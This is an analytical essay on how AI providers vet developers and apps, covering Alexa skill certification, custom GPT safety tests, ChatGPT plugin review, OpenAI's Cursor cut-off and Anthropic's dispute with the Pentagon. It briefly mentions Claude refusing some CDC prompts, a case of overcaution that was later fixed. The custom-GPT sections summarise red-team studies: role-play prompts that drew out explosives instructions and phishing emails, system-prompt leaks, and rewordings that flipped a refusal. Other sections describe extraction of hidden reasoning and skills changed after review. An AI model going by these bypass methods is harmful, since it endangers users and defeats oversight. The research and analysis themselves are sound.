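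Project December was a smaller case, and its maker, the game designer Jason Rohrer, refused to compromise. In 2020 he used a borrowed login from GPT-3's test period to build a website where people could chat with an AI character or create their own. Customers paid $5 for 1,000 credits. Users had to decide at the start how many credits to spend on a character, which became unstable and "died" as the credits ran out (Mitchell, 2022, *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*).

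One customer, Joshua Barbeau, used the site to create a character that imitated his dead fiancée. The San Francisco Chronicle published his story on 23 July 2021 (Nieman Storyboard, *The Simulation of Jessica*). The site became popular, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. OpenAI was concerned that people could train the characters to be racist or sexual, and asked him to restrict the service and add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and around the start of September OpenAI told him he was losing access (Futurism, *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*, 2021). Samantha, the character he had created himself, ran on weaker models for a while before he shut it down.

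Rohrer argued that talking to a chatbot was "the most private conversation you can have" and that adults could decide for themselves. He said the idea that chatbots could be dangerous was laughable. But the conversations were less private than he suggested, because every message already passed through OpenAI's systems, which checked for misuse. Families have also since sued chatbot companies over suicides, which makes his dismissal of the danger less convincing. Still, OpenAI's concern about sexual chat had little to do with Barbeau, who was using the site to grieve.

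Strangers had been using Project December for about a year before OpenAI intervened, even though apps with more than five users needed its approval. OpenAI may not have known about the app, since a review before launch works only for developers who submit to it, or it may have tolerated the app while it was small. OpenAI sanctioned it after press attention and Rohrer's own request, much as it suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report.

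### Vetting returns for the most capable models

In April 2025, within three years of dropping registration, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its API. A representative had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

This check could help against a developer who returns under a new company name after a ban, because getting another passport is harder than opening another account. But it applies only to certain models and features, so a toy that works well enough on an older or cheaper model may never trigger it. In March 2026, PIRG's testers still had to give OpenAI only basic details to build their mock teddy bear.

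The case for knowing the customer is stronger in cybersecurity. A program's owner and a criminal may use exactly the same words to ask a model to find a way to break into it, so no classifier can tell them apart from the request alone. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified security workers do more than ordinary customers can but still forbids malware and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic has a similar programme. Both companies also make exceptions for vetted life scientists, who may need to discuss dangerous viruses to develop vaccines.

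Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it restricted the model to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, to give them time to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. This excluded small businesses that wrote their own software, even if their owners were honest.

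Under OpenAI's newest approval rule, a service that lets other people use OpenAI's models directly needs OpenAI's review and approval from 20 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* names model routers and AI gateways as examples. An approved service must investigate suspected misuse, enforce the rules consistently and have protections that meet OpenAI's standards.

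This might help with a product like Alilo's bunny, whose requests may have reached OpenAI through someone else's account. If OpenAI suspected a problem, it could ask the approved gateway to find the customer responsible. But neither company would have to test the bunny first, since an app that uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval under this rule.

| Scheme | What the provider checks | Whom it refuses | Evidence of effect |
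|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 app review | Purpose, users, output limits and safeguards | Developers of open-ended chatbots and tweet generators, among others | OpenAI found that its length limit did little; no refusal rate published |
| Organisation identity check | A representative's identity document | Organisations without an acceptable document | Little public evidence |
| Trusted access for cyber and biology | Identity and professional purpose | People who can't show a legitimate need | Helps verified users directly; effect on attackers hard to observe |
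| Project Glasswing | Whether an organisation maintains important software | Everyone Anthropic did not select | Repaired flaws are a benefit, but don't measure attacks prevented |
| Approval of intermediaries | Safeguards and enforcement | Services that lack approval | Too recent to judge |

### Checking the customer or checking the product

Most of the newer schemes protect outsiders from the customer. For example, a hospital is safer if a criminal can't use a model to break into its computers. But a child who talks to an AI toy gains nothing from OpenAI having checked the toymaker's passport, and needs someone to check the toy itself.

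The developers of AI Dungeon and Project December would probably both have passed an identity check. OpenAI knew Latitude, which made AI Dungeon, well enough to feature the game in advertisements, and Rohrer, who made Project December, was a well-known designer who put his name on his website. The disputes were about what their products let people write and say, which an identity check doesn't cover.

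Providers have good reasons to prefer checking customers over testing their apps. A customer's identity stays the same when an app gets a new model, while a product test may be out of date within a week. The provider also doesn't need expertise in toys, medicine and tax. Refusing a customer is more effective when few competitors offer the same capability. Latitude could replace GPT-3 with another model that writes stories, but someone who wanted Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws had few alternatives in April 2026. That advantage shrinks as competitors and open-weight models improve, so this kind of vetting mainly provides temporary protection.

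Approval can also serve the provider's commercial interests. OpenAI announced its rule for intermediaries together with new rules on using its models to train other models. An intermediary that hides its customers could conceal a competitor copying OpenAI's work as well as a hacker, and the approval process would help OpenAI find both.

The distinction doesn't fit every case. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers, a restriction on products, to protect outsiders from propaganda. Its October 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence uses, where the customer may be a government agency whose identity is not in doubt, so OpenAI would have to judge the purpose. Its approval of intermediaries also depends partly on how their service works, since a gateway run by honest people may still have poor safeguards.

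Some checks meant to protect an app's users also remain. Anthropic promises to audit products used by minors, which requires examining age checks and filters as well as the company behind the product. So a provider can do this kind of work, and OpenAI did it for thousands of ordinary apps while access to GPT-3 was limited. It stopped before its models reached most of the public.

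## Amazon's voice skills and OpenAI's GPT Store: outside tests of vetting

An outsider can estimate how many bad apps a review lets through by submitting apps that should fail. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) did this with voice apps for Alexa and Google Assistant, the assistants in Amazon's and Google's smart speakers. These apps, which Amazon calls skills and Google called actions, tell stories, run quizzes or answer questions. Both companies said they checked every app against their policies before listing it.

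### How 234 bad skills passed

Between April 2019 and July 2020, the researchers submitted 234 skills to Amazon and 381 to Google. Each broke one of 55 rules, for example by promoting hate speech, making false claims about a medicine or asking a child for personal details. Most of the violations were easy to find. Many skills gave one short response and stopped, and the story skills asked for personal information in their opening sentence. The skills even announced, before the riskiest content, that they broke policy and were a test. The researchers removed the content once a skill passed, so that customers wouldn't hear it.

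| | Submitted | Certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 | 24% |

Amazon at first rejected 41 of the skills. The researchers added a counter to each so that the offending answer appeared only after, for example, the fifth session. Amazon's reviewers normally listened to fewer than three responses, and all 41 skills eventually passed. The 100 percent approval rate therefore applies to a developer willing to cheat and resubmit, but 82 percent of the skills had passed on the first attempt. The same trick was less useful at Google, which never approved 233 of the 381 submissions.

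Amazon's decisions were also inconsistent. It rejected a skill about art facts for hate speech, rejected it again for the narrower reason that children's skills may not contain such material, and approved it on the third attempt with the same content. Amazon also relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own skills. One children's skill asked for the user's full name, although its developer had stated on the form that it didn't collect personal information. Amazon certified the skill even though the skill's database showed that a reviewer or an automated tool had entered full names during the check.

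Cheng and colleagues suspect that Amazon put quantity before quality. Amazon and Google both rewarded developers for producing several skills, but Google normally allowed only 12 per account, while Amazon set no limit. Amazon's store had more than 100,000 skills, most of them unused. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers were outsiders and couldn't see what Amazon told its reviewers.

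If developers submit few bad apps, a store will contain few, even if its reviewer approves everything. A certifier with honest applicants can therefore easily look better at checking than it is. The researchers tested 755 of Amazon's children's skills, chosen because they had a privacy policy or low ratings, and found 31 that broke a rule, mostly by asking for personal details. In *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues later ran an automated test of 54,055 Alexa skills and found violations in 6,079, or 11 percent, compared with 3 percent for Google. Ordinary Alexa skills were thus much safer than the certification experiment might suggest, probably because most developers weren't trying to break the rules.

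### Why a skill's answers could change after approval

An Alexa skill's code ran on a server its developer controlled. Amazon turned the customer's speech into text, sent the relevant words to that server, and read out whatever came back. Amazon's reviewers had the phrases the skill could recognise, but not the code that chose the answers. A developer could rewrite every answer after approval, and neither Amazon nor Google required a new review.

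Collecting new kinds of information was a little harder, because a skill received only the types of words it had declared in advance. One that had declared first names couldn't start recording addresses. Cheng and colleagues got around this by declaring a type broad enough to accept first names, surnames, cities and streets. During the review, their skill for children asked only for a first name. After Amazon approved it, they changed the question, and the skill collected and stored a full name. They tested this only among themselves and then deleted the data.

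When the researchers reported their findings, Amazon replied that it had added certification checks. Their summary of the reply doesn't describe the checks or mention any plan to review skills again after a change. Google removed a children's action that had asked for the user's name. The researchers noticed that Google had also withdrawn a setting that let an action accept any words.

It is hard to tell how much Amazon's new checks helped. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) still called skill certification "a seemingly intractable problem" and blamed the platforms' design. McClaran et al. (2025), in *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe*, found that there was still little research on Alexa content that changes.

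In a survey of 203 people by Cheng and colleagues, 71 percent of Alexa users and 90 percent of Google Assistant users trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than nine in ten wanted certification to reject bad skills before publication, but a developer could get around such a check by changing a skill after approval. Amazon could have checked for such changes by sampling replies from approved skills, since every reply passed through its system before reaching the speaker.

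### Testing custom GPTs

OpenAI could see more of the products in its GPT Store. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can create without programming, by writing instructions and optionally uploading files or connecting it to outside services. OpenAI introduced GPTs in late 2023 and used both automated and human review before they could appear in the store. It supplied the model, ran the GPT on its own systems and held the creator's instructions, so it knew far more about a GPT than about an ordinary app that uses its API.

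*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this review worked. The researchers searched the store for 15 words, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", grouped by three things OpenAI prohibited: romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They found 821 GPTs and were able to test 782.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write five direct requests for each GPT, based on its title and description, that were meant to make it break a rule. A typical request was for instructions on building a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a longer version of each rule, which the researchers had written because OpenAI's wording was brief. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule. GPT-4o's verdicts matched a person's on 39 of the 40 answers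 the researchers checked.

In all, 459 GPTs (58.7 percent) failed. The failure rate was 98 percent for the romantic group, about two-thirds for the academic group and 7.4 percent for the cybersecurity group.

These figures don't describe the whole store, because the researchers looked for GPTs that were likely to break three particular rules. They also don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a forbidden answer. But the researchers made blunt requests without tricks, so a determined user might have got more forbidden answers. The romantic GPTs are the clearest failure of review, because OpenAI prohibited them, yet anyone could find them by typing "girlfriend" into the store's search box.

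The cybersecurity group looks better, but one of its GPTs could pass or fail depending on how the request was worded. It gave technical help with a monitoring tool when the request mentioned network administration, refused when told the target hadn't consented, and helped again when the request left consent out. A tester who tried only the second request would have approved it.

The researchers sent OpenAI their evidence. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which was impractical because there were hundreds. Two weeks after that, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store, including some that simulated romantic partners, helped with cheating or offered sexual guidance to teenagers.

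Cost doesn't seem a good excuse for missing the others. Writing the requests and judging the answers cost about $10 for all 782 GPTs, a little over a cent each. The researchers estimate that five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about $1.25. At the automated price, testing all of the roughly three million GPTs created by January 2024 would have cost less than $40,000, plus the cost of generating the answers.

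### When the fault lies in the provider's own model

Rodriguez and colleagues also put the same requests to ChatGPT without any customisation, and this worked for 688 of the 782 sets. Custom GPTs had failed on 382 of these 688 sets. Plain GPT-4 failed on 348 of those 382, or 91 percent, and passed the other 34. It also failed on 14 sets that the custom GPTs had passed. The results for GPT-4o were nearly identical.

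One of the most popular GPTs in the test was advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay on request. Its creator may never have thought about essays. The underlying model writes them when asked, and adding a few instructions about documents doesn't change that.

OpenAI's rule banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", which covers a GPT built for that purpose but not ChatGPT playing a boyfriend for one reply. The comparison therefore shows where the behaviour comes from, but not that OpenAI's own product broke OpenAI's rules. Customisation also contributed in the romantic group, where some creators gave their GPTs a romantic persona or inserted links to similar chatbots elsewhere.

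Still, the result is awkward for a certifier that makes the main component of the products it judges. If OpenAI had removed every academic GPT that would write an essay for a student, about two-thirds of the group would have gone, and the student could have got the same essay from ChatGPT. The GPTs' creators would have lost their products over behaviour they didn't cause and could only partly control. OpenAI could instead have changed the model, but ChatGPT might then have refused many harmless writing requests, and some customers would have left for a competitor. Such a provider will be tempted to set the standard for apps no higher than its own model already meets.

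Running each test on both the app and the plain model, and publishing both results, would help show who is responsible for a failure. In this study, 34 failures would have been attributed to the creators and 348 to OpenAI. If the danger is serious, the app should fail in either case, because a child who is told where the knives are is in the same danger whoever is to blame.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, blame creators more. They started from 14,904 GPTs and used prompts designed to get around safeguards. When they requested instructions for making explosives as part of a nostalgic role-play, 96.5 percent of GPTs complied. About 91 percent wrote an email that impersonated a bank's security team to trick someone into clicking a link. Judging by the counts for each category, the percentages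 are based on about 4,650 GPTs, because the researchers tested only 200 from each of two large miscellaneous groups.

Plain GPT-4 also failed the explosives test, but it refused to write the bank email. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customisation can weaken a model's defences, and that the few GPTs that resisted every attack had more careful creators. This differs from the finding of Rodriguez and colleagues, but both could be right, because a creator's instructions may make little difference to how a model handles direct requests and still make it easier to trick. For direct requests, the comparison across 688 sets is stronger evidence, because Ogundoyin and colleagues tested the plain models with only a handful of prompts.

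More than 92 percent of the GPTs revealed their creators' private instructions. This headline result has little to do with users' safety, because such leaks mainly hurt creators, whose work others could copy.

Both studies tested GPTs that ran on models OpenAI has long since replaced, so the exact failure rates are out of date. Newer models may refuse more of these requests.

### Where the GPTs sent people's data

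Creators were clearly responsible for some failures. A GPT that connects to an outside service can send it parts of the conversation, and OpenAI required creators of such GPTs to link to a privacy policy. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues examined 5,286 of these GPTs using data from 2024. They used a trained classifier to sort the 44,102 items in the technical descriptions of what each GPT could send, then compared them with the linked policies.

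About 35 percent of the items could carry personal or sensitive data. These included fairly harmless things, such as the user's language, but also passwords (779 items) and medical history (98 items). 792 GPTs, or 15 percent, had a policy that covered everything they could send. Of those, 753 had no personal data to disclose, so 39 GPTs both collected personal data and fully disclosed it.

Many developers evidently treated OpenAI's requirement as a formality. Hundreds of the links led to policies on google.com that had nothing to do with the GPTs, and 142 led to a Canadian government site. An automatic check that the link worked would have passed many of these, but a reviewer who opened the page would have noticed the problem within seconds.

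The researchers also set up three services to see what ChatGPT would send them. One asked for the user's original message and told the model to mask any names, but the model sent the whole message with the names included. Some real creators had written the same instruction and may have believed it protected their users.

Other researchers found similar gaps. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 4,592 outside connections and reports that only 5.8 percent clearly disclosed what they collected. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited. The problem persisted in May 2026, when *Do No Harm?* reported on 170 medical GPTs that could send data to outside services. Only 73 had a privacy policy the researchers could open.

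### The ChatGPT plugin directory

OpenAI now has a more demanding review for plugins, which let ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use outside services. A plugin might search someone's notes or order groceries. It can contain written instructions for the model, a connection to the developer's server, or both. The server provides tools that each do one thing, such as finding a note or sending an email, for the model to use.

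Developers must verify their identity or their company's before publishing. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every plugin to be suitable for a general audience, including users aged 13 to 17, and prohibit plugins that explicitly target children under 13. A tutoring app for 12-year-olds couldn't be listed, although its developer could still build it on OpenAI's API.

Each tool must carry three labels: whether it only reads information, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet. ChatGPT's safeguards draw on these labels, so if a developer labelled a tool that deletes files as read-only, ChatGPT might apply too few safeguards to it. OpenAI checks the labels automatically, and developers can appeal against its findings.

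Before the human review, automated systems also look at the plugin's description and tools. Any instructions bundled with the plugin must pass safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours, according to OpenAI. Some other findings don't block submission, and the review team considers them instead.

Reviewers get a working test account if the service requires a login. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also asks developers of server-based plugins for a video, five examples of the plugin working and three requests that it should not carry out. Developers choose these three requests themselves, as they chose the bad input for OpenAI's GPT-3 reviews. OpenAI's example is a plugin that can only search and read notes, and two of its three requests are to transfer $100 and to delete all the notes. The plugin has no tool for either, so refusing them proves very little.

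OpenAI does more than Amazon did to check changes made after approval. It scans each plugin's server every day and compares the tools with the published versions. New tools must pass automated checks before anyone can use them. If an existing tool's description changes, the old description stays in place until the new one passes.

But the server can still change its behaviour while the description stays the same. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explain that OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not the server's code, and that changes on the server "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them". If a note-searching plugin started copying every search to an advertising company, its name, description and labels could all stay the same, and the daily comparison would find nothing. If it started returning bad content instead, OpenAI could in principle notice,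 because the results pass through ChatGPT.

OpenAI may remove an approved plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. It also reviews reports from users, and developers can appeal.

### Safety rules and commercial rules

The same review enforces rules that protect users and rules that seem to protect OpenAI's business.

| Rule for plugins | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| No collecting passwords, payment card data, health records or government identity numbers | Users' safety |
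| Accurate labels on tools | Users' safety |
| No sales of weapons, prescription drugs or gambling | Safety of users and others |
| No sales of subscriptions, credits or other digital products | Probably commercial |
| The plugin must do something that ChatGPT and Codex can't already do | Partly commercial |
| No higher prices or worse features than on the developer's own site | Benefits users and OpenAI |
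| No suggestion that OpenAI made or endorses the plugin | Benefits users and OpenAI |

A plugin may sell a kettle but not a crossword subscription, although the subscription is no more dangerous. OpenAI gives no reason for this ban in its guidelines and describes it as the current position, so it may be temporary. The rule about existing features keeps out pointless copies, but it could also keep out a rival to one of OpenAI's own features. Developers would trust the safety review more easily if OpenAI recorded safety rejections separately from other rejections and published both totals.

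The ban on implied endorsement prevents developers from presenting approval as a certificate. This protects users from trusting a plugin too much and is consistent with OpenAI's disclaimers about third-party apps. But OpenAI may itself promote a few plugins or have ChatGPT suggest them. It chooses these for usefulness and user satisfaction, and its guidelines don't mention a stricter safety test for them.

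Anthropic has a comparable directory of connectors, which link its assistant Claude to outside services. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either directory like the one Cheng and colleagues ran on Alexa, so the requirements are much better documented than the results of vetting.

Researchers could run a similar test fairly simply. They could submit some plugins that break a rule from the start and others that add a harmless but forbidden advertisement to their answers only after approval, then report what share of the first group passed and how many days the second group lasted. They would need permission, since OpenAI can remove developers for hidden behaviour, and Rodriguez and colleagues had to break its terms of service just to automate their questions. OpenAI and Anthropic could grant it to independent researchers and agree in advance to let them publish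 the results.

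## Enforcing terms against a rival and a government: Cursor and the Pentagon

OpenAI took little commercial risk when it suspended FoloToy, a small toymaker that didn't compete with it. In 2026, two providers clashed with much larger customers. OpenAI tried to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that a competitor had just bought, and Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model without restrictions.

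### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

Cursor is a program for writing code with help from AI models. It offers models from several companies, and OpenAI had worked with it for nearly four years. In June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company. Fortune (2026) describes the purchase as a way for SpaceX to get a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

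SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down the contract, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

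The contract let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so OpenAI couldn't wait long to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and kept its existing models available in the meantime, but it would not supply new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that Astra could attack well-defended computer systems without human help.

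Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, replied that the companies were talking and that Cursor had long treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure (Crowdfund Insider, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*). He also said that OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Truell had reason to play down the loss, and a share of traffic doesn't show how many customers would leave if Cursor stopped offering those models.

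OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Grok Build customers can now use the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Grok Build said it was committed to offering a variety of outside models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

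### Safety, copying and competition

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cut Cursor off. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument" and strengthens OpenAI's own Codex. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the cut-off as an escalation of Musk's feud with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost in May, when a jury found he had sued too late.

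The planned cut-off would only partly have addressed OpenAI's stated worry. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. SpaceX's software would still have handled the answers, so a company determined to copy them would have had some opportunity. Withholding Astra makes more sense as a precaution, given what OpenAI thought Astra might be able to do.

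OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, mainly because of the risk of broken terms. It did not claim that Cursor was unsafe for its users. Broken terms can still be a safety matter, though. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회*, describes OpenAI's argument that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in hacking or biology without the original model's safeguards. But distillation also helps competitors catch up. OpenAI would want to forbid it for either reason, so the ban reveals little about OpenAI's motive.

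It is also unclear what changed between August and December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both teams. 송 links this progress to a new defence against copying a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. In OpenAI's internal tests, attackers extracted this reasoning in 54.0 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model ties its hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read it.

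If this was the progress OpenAI meant, it supports OpenAI's explanation, because making distillation harder would not remove a purely commercial reason to weaken a competitor. But OpenAI has not confirmed the connection. The new defence protects only the hidden reasoning, so SpaceX could still collect the ordinary answers. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used the threat of a cut-off to bargain for a better contract. The companies could largely settle the question by publishing the conditions on SpaceX's use of outputs and saying who checks them.

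### Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf

Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier to Windsurf, another coding tool. In June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. News outlets reported at the time that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that computing power was short and that Anthropic wanted to save it for lasting partners.

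After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, the start-up Cognition bought the company in July and announced that the tool had full access to the latest Claude models again. Windsurf's product can't have changed much in those few weeks, so its expected owner was probably the main reason for the restriction. A shortage of computing power may have contributed, but it would have had to ease at about the same time as the change of buyer.

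Kaplan's explanation was at least easy to understand, since he didn't present the decision as a judgment of Windsurf's safety. Companies commonly refuse to supply competitors, and customers can take that into account when they choose a tool. Such a refusal would be a bigger problem if the provider also certified the tool. If Windsurf had lost a safety certificate from Anthropic along with its access to Claude, customers would have assumed that Anthropic had found a fault. A provider that certified apps would need to be able to stop supplying one without withdrawing its certificate, or at least to state publicly that the reason was commercial.

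### Two restrictions on the military's use of Claude

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a customer trying to remove its provider's rules. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

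According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions. It could not see directly how the department used the model. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring could not block anything. Anthropic could therefore see less of the Pentagon's use of Claude than of a toymaker's, and might have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

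In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The clause would therefore not have met his concern.

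Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both a danger and essential.

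Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing even non-military business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

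Other providers were more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the department's wording that week, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but Altman said its contract also reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement of human responsibility for the use of force. If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it punished Anthropic for. However, OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, which Anthropic thought inadequate.

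### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, said that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Military commanders also need to know that a system will work when they need it.

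Beyond the written restrictions, the department worried, according to Lawfare's account of its case, that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into Claude that reflected the company's private moral views and put lives at risk. It could point to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. There was no sign that anyone had blocked the prompts maliciously.

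Anthropic argues that it had asked for these limits openly and that the department could buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. This answers much of the objection about a private veto, since the government can still buy elsewhere what one company declines to sell. It is less convincing once the military has built its systems around one model and would need months to replace it.

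The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the department used two separate laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the bans and the first designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled the bans and the first designation unlawful |
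| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation by 2 votes to 1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. The government had first relied on a claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, but later backed away from it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin noted that officials had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after the ban and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

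The majority in Washington gave more weight to what Anthropic might do in future. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had relied partly on Anthropic's lack of access to models already installed, but Anthropic still designs each new version before delivery. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

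The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Lin's ruling against the much wider boycott came under the other law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

The majority's concern would apply to almost any provider that updates its models and has views about their use. The department could reduce the risk by testing each version before installing it and by requiring Anthropic to list what the model refuses to do. Tests can't find every hidden behaviour, but they would be better evidence than the department's opinion of the company's attitude.

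### When refusal pays and when it is punished

Both disputes change the costs and benefits of suspending a customer. The table adds competition and retaliation to the earlier example of a $300,000-a-year customer and a $20 million loss from traced harm. The added figures are also invented.

| Customer | Further effect of refusing | Net yearly cost of refusing | Chance of traced harm at which refusing breaks even |
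|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developer | None | $300,000 | 1.5% |
| Competitor | Provider gains $200,000 from users who switch to its own product | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Competitor with more users to lose | Provider gains $400,000 in the same way | None, since it gains $100,000 | Refusing pays even at 0% |
| Customer that can retaliate | Provider loses $1.7 million elsewhere | $2 million | 10% |

A provider guided only by money might therefore cut off a harmless competitor and keep supplying a powerful customer that poses more than six times the risk it would accept from an ordinary developer. Apple faces the temptation to cut off harmless competitors in its App Store, where it reviews apps that compete with its own.

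Anthropic went against this arithmetic when it refused a customer that had threatened to damage its business across the whole federal government. Lin found that the government's measures threatened to cripple the company. A refusal this expensive is much better evidence of sincere concern than one that takes business from a competitor. But Anthropic may also have gained goodwill from customers and staff who agreed with it, and sincerity doesn't show that it drew its limits in the right place.

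The punishment may also have influenced companies that never went to court. A smaller provider that couldn't survive months of lost sales would have to think hard before refusing a government. At most, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude, but not AI in general, out of the uses it objected to, since the department could turn to providers with looser terms.

### Telling a safety decision from a commercial one

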